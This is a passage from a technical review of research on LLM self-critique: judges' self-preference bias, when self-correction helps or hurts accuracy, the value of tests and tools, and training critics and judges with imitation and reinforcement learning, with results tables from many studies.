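Garcia then tested whether a model reads its own work more critically than work it didn't write. Qwen 2.5 3B attempted 300 problems and solved 147. For these 147, Garcia gave the model its own steps, followed by a wrong final answer. The model repeated the wrong answer 69% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 63% for solutions it had not written. When its own steps ended with the right answer, it answered correctly 88% of the time.

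When a model rereads its solution and gives the same answer, it may only have copied the last line. Hiding the final answer before the review would force the model to work it out from the steps. This could catch a last line that doesn't follow from the steps, but not an error in the steps. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a bias called fallacy oversight, in which a judge also ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct.

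Garcia's result may not apply to strong models. On the same 100 problems, Qwen 2.5 followed 59% of the wrong last lines with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. Microsoft's Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, followed 30%, so size was not the only factor. Garcia tested no frontier models.

The task also differs from an ordinary review because Garcia asked for the answer and did not tell the models to look for mistakes. When a model makes a real error, its last line usually agrees with its faulty steps, so there is no contradiction to notice. The models Phan and colleagues tested often recovered from an error inserted in the middle of their reasoning, but they could redo the calculation before giving a final answer.

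### Do models favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text higher than text by others. It is hard to measure because a judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased or may have written better ones.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with known answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without authorship labels. Most of their preference for their own answers was justified. When only one of the two mathematics answers was right and Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Such cases were rare because the model made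 few errors.

The researchers call this second rate harmful self-preference, and they tested whether reasoning before the verdict reduces it. These are the results for mathematics:

| Judge | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning model built on the same or a similar base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 23% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | 21% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 19% | 17% |
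| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 56% | 35% |

Reasoning lowered the rate for every judge. The first two columns give the cleaner comparison, because the same model judged the same answers in both. The reasoning models in the last column judged their own answers, so they had different errors to find. Reasoning helped less on multiple-choice questions, which depend more on knowledge.

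However, a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't see that the answer is wrong. If so, it should be just as likely to accept another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, while keeping the question and the competing answer the same. Their measure of self-preference is

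self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the methods of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33%, but this was 5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

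Some bias remained, especially in larger models. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' errors, although this comparison used only 20 problems. The researchers had no answer key for open-ended tasks such as translation, so they used other models' verdicts to decide which answer was worse, and the results for those tasks depend on those verdicts.

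With this control, reasoning first reduced self-preference only in some cases. The Qwen models appeared to favour themselves more after reasoning, and self-preference also tended to rise on the multiple-choice questions. These results are compatible with the table above. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answers 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 50% of the time. If reasoning lowers these rates to 30% and 15%, the judge accepts half as many of its own errors, but its self-preference grows from 10 percentage points to 15. This change would help a developer who wants a model to catch its own mistakes, but it would make the judge's ranking of several models less fair.

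*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often each judge preferred its own open-ended answers with how often a majority of three other models preferred them. The majority verdict matched people's choices on 74 of 100 pairs. Qwen 2.5 32B chose its own answers 2.6 percentage points more often than the outside judges did, and two reasoning models built on the same base did so by 4.8 and 0.6 points. The study prompted the judges to output only a letter, so it shows that reasoning models can favour their own answers, but not how reasoning before the verdict affects that preference.

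Style seems to explain part of the preference. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, the excess for Llama 3.1 8B (the version trained only on text prediction) fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Using a different judge may not solve the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research that found judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly.

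### Human readers

According to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as language models.

In *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues measured how explanations affect people's trust. Participants saw multiple-choice questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. With the model's default explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Their estimates also separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well than the model's token probabilities did.

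The researchers then varied how long the explanations were and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" for doubtful answers, people's confidence came closer to the model's and they recognised wrong answers better. A version published in 2025 added short-answer questions and found the same pattern.

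The models in these experiments are now old, but the effect of length doesn't depend on a model being weak. A better model's explanations may make its remaining errors more convincing, as DeepSeek's reasoning did for the judges in Tu and colleagues' study. Critiques helped the contractors in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, who found more of the planted flaws than those who worked alone. They were looking for flaws, and the critiques gave them specific places to check, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants read arguments for the answer.

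## Does self-critique lead to better answers?

When a model reviews its own answers, it fixes some of the wrong ones and breaks some of the right ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *b* the share of those that the review breaks, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right. When it revises them, it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and changes 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 79.2%. The model is more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but accuracy still falls because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

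Review raises accuracy only if *b* is less than *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is the model's starting accuracy, *f* is the share of its errors it fixes, and *b* is the share of its right answers it breaks. A model that fixes 20% of its errors must break less than 5% of its right answers to gain accuracy if it starts at 80%, but less than about 1% if it starts at 95%. Review therefore becomes riskier as models improve, unless their judgment improves too. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% accuracy, a model that breaks more than one right answer in 19 loses accuracy even if it fixes every error.

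Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often 29 open models corrected wrong answers and how often they replaced right ones with wrong ones when revising. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and lost 19% of its right ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, Llama 3.1 70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and lost only 5% of its right ones. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points from 17%, while the 70B model's fell by 1.1 points from 89%, because the 70B model had few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose.

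Both rates depend on how well the model judges its answers, because it has to doubt an answer before it can fix a wrong one or break a right one. Suppose a model with 95% accuracy doubts half of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, which is fairly good judgment. If it corrects 40% of the wrong answers it doubts and replaces 20% of the right answers it doubts with wrong ones, *f* is 20% and *b* is 2%, and its accuracy falls to 94.1%. If it never doubted a right answer, *b* would be zero and the review could not lower its accuracy.

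### The first results

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early case for self-critique. In its method, a model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the answer using the feedback, for up to four rounds. Examples in the prompt showed the model how to name a particular flaw and suggest a concrete change in its feedback. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, for instance, the feedback was that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

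The table shows some of the results for GPT-4. The dialogue scores are the share of comparisons each version won against the other.

| Task | First answer | After self-critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Using all the words or ideas on a list | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making a program faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Solving school mathematics problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

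Self-critique barely improved answers to math problems. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to notice errors. ChatGPT said that everything looked good on 94% of the problems. The gain exceeded 5 percentage points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

"Self-Refine" also tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. When ChatGPT rewrote programs, its success rate rose from 23.9% to 24.8% without feedback, to 26.0% with general feedback such as a request to make the code more efficient, and to 27.5% with specific feedback. Most of this small gain therefore came from the feedback. Feedback made a much larger difference when ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of a text, where it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with general feedback and 0% with none.

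Anthropic's researchers had found less benefit from critiques in *Constitutional AI* a few months earlier. They had a model criticise its own harmful reply according to a written principle and then rewrite it, and compared this with having it rewrite the reply without a critique. Another model, trained to score harmlessness, gave the critiqued revisions better scores when the writer was a small model, but there was no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. The request to remove harmful content may have been enough to improve them without a critique. The researchers kept the critiques in their main experiments because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

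### The case against self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published in October 2023 by Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported a much more negative result. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, without any outside information. Their accuracy usually fell, both on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

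| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 was tested on only 200 of the GSM8K problems, and the first review lowered its score from 191 right answers to 183. Reitich works out from these totals that the review broke between 8 and 17 right answers. It broke 8 if it fixed none of the nine wrong answers and 17 if it fixed all nine, but the totals don't show how many it fixed.

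Some of the damage came from the wording of the review prompt. One prompt had the model "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems to find. The researchers tried three other prompts with GPT-4 Turbo. The least harmful, which asked it to verify whether the answer was correct and to explain, lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by only half a percentage point. But none of the prompts raised its accuracy on either test. Zhang saw a similar pattern in 2026 with 11 open models on BoolQ. All five review prompts lowered accuracy on average, the neutral one least. With the prompts that pushed harder for a change, the additional right answers broken outnumbered the additional wrong answers fixed.

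Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested self-critique on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks under fixed rules. Self-critique improved results only modestly, because the model accepted many plans that didn't work. In a later test by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 40% of the puzzles without self-critique, 55% with it, and 87% when a reliable program checked its plans instead.

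These results could mean that models fail to notice their errors or that they can't fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. The models were bad at finding the first wrong step in a chain of thought, even though the mistakes were logical errors that a careful reader could identify. But when the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its accuracy improved on all five kinds of problem, so the main obstacle was finding the error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the first test with reasoning models and concluded that they had started to develop the ability to find errors. However, the mistakes in that test came from an older model, and a reasoning model may find those easier to recognise than its own.

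### Why the early studies disagreed

Some of the studies that found a benefit used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The researchers kept right answers and had the model retry wrong ones, so the review could fix errors but never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% under this rule, but fell to 41.8% when the correct answers weren't used.

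Even that gain required little insight. The questions have five options, so four remain once the first choice is known to be wrong. A model that picked a new one at random in each of two rounds would find the right answer half the time, raising its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look better than it is. One of Madaan and colleagues' tasks was to write sentences that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly state that the model had to use all of them. The feedback then pointed out the missing ones. Self-correction raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67% in that study. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, ChatGPT covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

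The large gain for Llama 3.1 8B in Zhang's study may have a similar cause. Its initial accuracy of 17% on GSM8K is suspiciously low, since Command R7B, a model of about the same size, can solve 88% of these problems. The first prompt may have given Llama too little room to work out its answer, and the second attempt gave it another chance.

Finally, self-correction takes more computation than a single answer, so it should be compared with other ways to use that computation. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of ChatGPT criticise each other's answers and then revise their own. Using nine responses, this method solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Choosing the most common of nine independent answers solved 88.2%.

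Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and found these problems in many of the positive studies. They count *Constitutional AI* among those studies because its first prompt did not tell the model to avoid harmful content. The revisions may still have been useful for training, but a fair test of self-correction has to start from the best answer the model can give. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown models improving such answers through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking is unusually easy. One such task is naming politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately.

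They also criticised the negative studies, most of which used simple prompts for the critique. A failure in those studies showed only that those prompts didn't work, and better instructions might help the model find more errors.

### Checking a plan step by step

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, on Blocksworld planning problems. After writing a plan, the model went through each action in turn. It looked up the conditions under which the rules allow the action, checked whether they held, and wrote down where the blocks would then be. If it judged the plan correct, it stopped. Otherwise, it wrote a new plan with its earlier plans and critiques in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

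| Task | First plan | With self-critique | With a reliable checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Delivering packages | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Finding a way through locked rooms | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| The same with harder layouts | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

On the first task, a majority vote among five critiques of each plan raised the success rate further, to 89.3%. Self-critique also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. It did not help the much smaller Gemma 2 27B on Blocksworld.

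Most of the improvement came from the instructions for the critique. Bohnet and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Blocksworld puzzles by removing parts of the instructions. When the prompt asked the model only to verify the plan with a chain of thought, its success rate was 57.5%, compared with 56.1% for its first plans. An instruction to verify each action raised the rate to 64.0%. Spelling out the three steps for checking an action raised it to 74.4%, and including the rules of the puzzle raised it to 79.5%. A general request to reason about the plan therefore helped very little, although the same model could check plans quite well when the prompt specified what to check.

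The new method differed from the 2023 tests in more than the critique. GPT-4 had planned in ordinary language, while Gemini used a formal notation and saw 16 solved examples before it wrote its first plan. Gemini could also try again up to ten times. These differences may explain part of the gap between the two results, but they can't explain why the success rate fell so much when Bohnet and colleagues simplified the critique.

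Blocksworld also suits self-critique unusually well, because the prompt contains all the rules and the model can check every step against them. Gemini very rarely rejected a correct plan, so it had few chances to replace one with a wrong plan. Its main error was to accept plans that didn't work. The main comparison had no variant that kept the verdict but left the written critique out of the next prompt. The critiques may therefore have helped Gemini write better plans, or Gemini may have used them only to decide when to try again.

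### Do newer models correct themselves better?

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks included SAT, the same kind of formula problem as the 3-SAT task in Saunders and colleagues' study; BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems; and the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The study reports how many answers changed in each direction, so *b* and *f* can be calculated.

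| Model and test | First answer | Right answers broken (*b*) | Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | After review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 20.0% |

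On SAT, a model can check its answer by substituting its chosen values into each clause. The models fixed most of their errors there and almost never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Review also tended to help more on BBEH problems that two judge models rated as easier to verify.

Gemini's result on BBEH shows how few right answers a strong model can break before self-critique stops helping. It fixed a quarter of its errors and broke 3.5% of its right answers. At 84% accuracy, breaking 4.8% would have cancelled out those fixes. Its accuracy rose by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

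DeepSeek's gain on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence of self-correction. The model changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because it had so few right answers to lose. The exam consists of questions that strong models had failed, so a model's first choice is often a tempting wrong option, and switching to almost any other option could raise its score.

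The largest gains, on SAT, also came without a separate critique. The model looked at the problem and its answer again, then wrote a revised answer. This shows that a second look can help a great deal when the model can easily check the answer, even if it doesn't first describe what is wrong. The researchers used a written critique only for BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, where the gains were smaller, but the tasks were different, so this doesn't show that the critique was harmful. Stav and colleagues did not compare the second look with a majority vote or any other use of the same computation.

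Zhang's results are more negative. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. BoolQ questions are yes-or-no and often involve no calculation to repeat, so a model that changes its answer may have little basis for doing so except the suggestion to reconsider.

One remedy is to revise only some of the answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to request a revision, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. Other classifiers blocked useful revisions. One left Qwen3-Coder at 56.1% on the causal test, where revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because some of the classifiers may not have been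 tested on entirely separate data.

Stronger models may also be worse at fixing the errors they still make. According to Lee, a study by Li (2026) found that weaker models corrected a higher share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. If that holds generally, *f* falls as *a* rises, and self-correction helps a strong model only if it turns even fewer right answers into wrong ones. None of these studies tested self-correction without outside help in the most capable models of late 2026.

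### Correcting an error halfway through

Reasoning models often correct themselves before they answer, without a separate request to review their work. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, inserting an error and letting the model continue. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, and the inserted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem stated 1.2 and restarted the calculation.

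The table shows how often five of the seven models reached the right answer on GSM8K. For the last column, another model wrote the beginning of each solution.

| Model | No error | Error in its own solution | Error in another model's solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
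| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

The reasoning model R1 recovered from nearly all the errors. QwQ, also a reasoning model, recovered much more often when it had written the beginning of the solution itself. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ starts to check its work only when the text resembles its usual style. Llama and Qwen, both ordinary chat models, recovered in more than 40% of cases when the error was in their own solution, so models can have some ability to self-correct without being trained as reasoning models.

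The inserted errors, like those in Phan and colleagues' experiment, may be easier for a model to overcome than its own, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model noticed the error, so *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates cases in which a model fixes the inserted error from those in which it silently bypasses the error and reaches the right answer. Models fixed the error in 27% of the continuations.

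Models that can recognize unhelpful reasoning don't always recover from it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of DeepSeek R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on passages of reasoning that would not help them solve a problem. Some passages were empty rambling, some solved an unrelated problem or a slightly altered version of the right one, and some contained errors that led to a wrong answer. The researchers asked the models whether each passage was helpful. In a separate test, they inserted the passage into a model's own chain of thought and let the model continue.

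The models nearly always identified rambling and unrelated reasoning when asked about it. But when unrelated reasoning appeared in their own chain of thought, they often kept working on the wrong problem, and their accuracy dropped sharply. Larger models recovered less well than smaller ones from short unrelated passages, even when instructed to re-evaluate their reasoning.

When the reasoning contained real errors, however, the models were also bad at recognizing that it was wrong. They were much better at solving the problems themselves than at telling whether someone else's solution was correct. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the faulty reasoning helped considerably, but the models still did worse than if they had never seen it. It may therefore be better to discard a doubtful solution and start again than to ask the model to repair it.

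### Why tests and tools help

A model reviews its own answer using the same knowledge that produced it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem circularity. If the model lacks a fact, reflection cannot supply it.

The result of a test doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. Suppose a model writes a program to average a list of numbers but doesn't account for an empty list. It may reread the program several times and still miss the error. But a test that runs the program on an empty list will fail, with an error message showing that the program tried to divide by zero on a particular line. The message gives the model the location of the error, which Tyen and colleagues' models needed. If the program passes every test, the system can leave it alone, so the review will rarely break a working program.

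Other tools help in similar ways. A calculator gives the correct sum even if the model would repeat its mistake, and a search engine can supply a fact that the model never learned. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can try again as often as necessary without the checker eventually accepting a bad argument.

Kamoi and colleagues' survey discusses CRITIC, a method in which a model revises its answers to mathematics problems after running code. The method improved the answers, but not when the model couldn't run code. Studies with search engines are harder to interpret. If the model can search only during the review, the improvement may come from the search alone, since a model allowed to search before its first answer could have found the same facts then.

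External checks also have limits. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested input, and a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Tayal and colleagues point out that the model can also misread a correct error message and change the wrong part of a program. For an essay or a research proposal, there may be no reliable test.

Outside information can also make a model's answers worse. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading a worked solution by a weaker model from Mistral. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral's model read Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and changed only 10 from right to wrong. Another model's solutions help only if they are right often enough, or if the model reading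 them can tell when they are wrong.

### Can models act on perfect feedback?

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that didn't have to find their own errors. They asked 19 models to write texts that met precise requirements, such as an exact number of words, certain words in certain positions, or a fixed number of sentences without any forbidden words. After each draft, a program listed everything that was still wrong. If a text was seven words too long, for example, the program gave its length, the target and the number of words to remove. The models could revise up to eight times.

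The strongest models almost always met all the requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. But the average across all the models was only 55.5%, and the smallest Qwen3 model reached 17.4%. Size did not explain all the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and the larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. In another test, several models revised the same drafts, and Llama still did far better than the others, so its advantage did not come from writing better first drafts.

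Some models responded to the feedback without following it. One version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged when the feedback called for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more. Depending on the type of requirement, 79% to 90% of failed attempts also included an exact copy of an earlier draft, even though the program had already listed what was wrong with it.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the record of earlier attempts was causing the models to repeat their drafts. They took cases in which Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B had repeated a draft, and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. The models became more likely to write something new in the next revision, by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. But their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. With other models and requirements, deleting the record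 sometimes made repetition more common.

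## Does training make critiques and self-evaluation more reliable?

Most of the models described so far were only prompted to judge or correct answers. Developers can also train a model for these tasks. One way is to train it to imitate good critiques, as Saunders and colleagues did with critiques written by contractors. Good critiques are expensive to collect, so much of the recent work instead uses reinforcement learning, which needs only answers whose quality is already known.

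### Rewarding the right verdict

Training a judge to reason before its verdict usually works like this:

1. Take a question and an answer with a known label, such as "wrong".
2. Have the model write several critiques of the answer, each ending in a verdict.
3. Give each critique a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward. Then adjust the model so that critiques with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

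Suppose the model writes eight critiques of the wrong total, $295, in the bookstore problem. Three find the faulty sum, two reject the answer because it "left out the $45 books" (which it didn't), and three accept it. The reward depends only on the verdict, so each rejection earns 1 and each acceptance earns 0, for an average of 0.625. Subtracting that average leaves each rejection with +0.375 and each acceptance with −0.625. Training therefore reinforces the invented flaw as strongly as the real one.

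Over many problems, sound reasoning should still become more common, since it leads to the right verdict more often. But when there are only two possible verdicts, worthless reasoning reaches the right one about half the time, so the training signal is noisy.

### The first trained critics

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained small Gemma models to score solutions to mathematics problems, so that a system could generate many solutions to a problem and return the one with the highest score. They compared three kinds of verifier. The first was a standard classifier that outputs a number. The second answered "Is the answer correct?" with Yes or No, and its score was the probability of "Yes", much like a trained version of P(True). The third wrote a step-by-step critique before answering Yes or No, and its score was the average probability of "Yes" over 32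 critiques.

In one problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. One solution divided 90 by the total of 7.5 hours and got 12% as the share of time spent editing. The classifier scored this solution 0.84. The critic pointed out that the editing time should be in hours, which makes the answer 20%, and scored the solution 0.25.

The critic learned by imitating critiques from a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping every critique with the right verdict wasn't enough, because many were poor and had reached it by chance. They got much better results by showing Gemini a correct solution while it wrote the critiques. The critic never saw these solutions.

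The Yes-or-No verifier did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so most of the gain came from writing critiques. The table compares the classifier and the critic on four mathematics tests after training only on school problems.

| Test | Single solution | Chosen by classifier | Chosen by critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
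| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement over a single solution comes from having many solutions to choose from. The critiques added between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points, with larger gains on the harder tests.

Written critiques also take more computation. On a set of competition problems, the critic matched the classifier's result with only 5 solutions instead of 32. But it wrote 32 critiques per solution, or 160 in total, while the classifier produced just 32 quick scores. Fewer critiques might be enough, since on school mathematics averaging two was already better than using one.

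*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to reward models, which score responses when developers train chat models. A standard reward model reads a response and outputs a score. It learns from pairs of responses to score the preferred one higher. The models in this paper first wrote a critique of the response, then gave a score that could draw on it.

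Training models to write a critique before each score raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and by 5.84 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. Accuracy rose in all four categories, and on chat and safety the small model with critiques beat the large one without them. However, the models with critiques were also trained on critiques from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and the standard models were not. Part of the gain may come from this extra training data rather than from writing a critique before each score.

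In the main version, the model first learned to imitate the 405B model's critiques, then wrote its own and learned to score responses from those. When it learned to score from the 405B model's critiques instead, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the small model and 3.03 for the large one. Learning to score from excellent critiques evidently prepares a model poorly for using its own weaker critiques later.

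Averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques helped only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.70 points. On those tasks, the small model gained consistently only on responses with one or two steps. On longer responses, accuracy fell after eight critiques, as would be expected if the critic repeats its mistakes on long solutions.

Later methods reduce the need for a stronger teacher. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, for example, a model writes its own critiques, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model then trains jointly on writing critiques and predicting scores.

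### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges that compare two responses. The judge reasons and then scores each response from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points for ranking the responses correctly and loses 1.5 for ranking them incorrectly, with smaller bonuses for scores close to the labels. GPT-4 provided the training labels. The table shows how well judges based on Qwen 2.5 7B matched human preferences on a different dataset. F1 combines precision and recall, so a judge can't score well by favouring the most common verdict.

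| Judge | Agreement | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training as a judge | 64.0% | 59.8 |
| Imitation of labelled judgments | 73.6% | 68.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 75.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded only for format and order | 75.8% | 70.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for longer reasoning | 78.3% | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model | 78.7% | 72.5 |

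Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation here, but its advantage in agreement was less than two points on held-out pairs labelled by GPT-4. The bonus for longer reasoning lowered F1 and left agreement unchanged. In their ablations, Chen and colleagues changed the reward but kept the reasoning, so their results don't show how well the same training would work for a judge that gives only scores.

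This reward also doesn't discourage overconfidence. A judge that ranks two responses in the wrong order loses 1.5 points whether it scores them 10 and 1 or 6 and 5. When the order is right, the judge gets a small bonus if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as the gap in the label.

### Learning to judge one's own text

These judges learned to assess other models' answers. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues instead trained models at Meta to judge their own answers right after writing them. After each answer, the model writes a short critique and a verdict, a step the researchers call post-thinking.

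In the safety experiments, a model with 1.4 billion parameters continued a text and then judged whether its continuation was safe. It learned by imitating a separate judge model's critiques. As training made its continuations safer, nearly all the examples were labelled "safe", and the model began to answer "safe" almost every time. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, it labelled fewer than 10% as unsafe. Tan and colleagues fixed this by training the verdict only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation, which brought its accuracy to about 86%.

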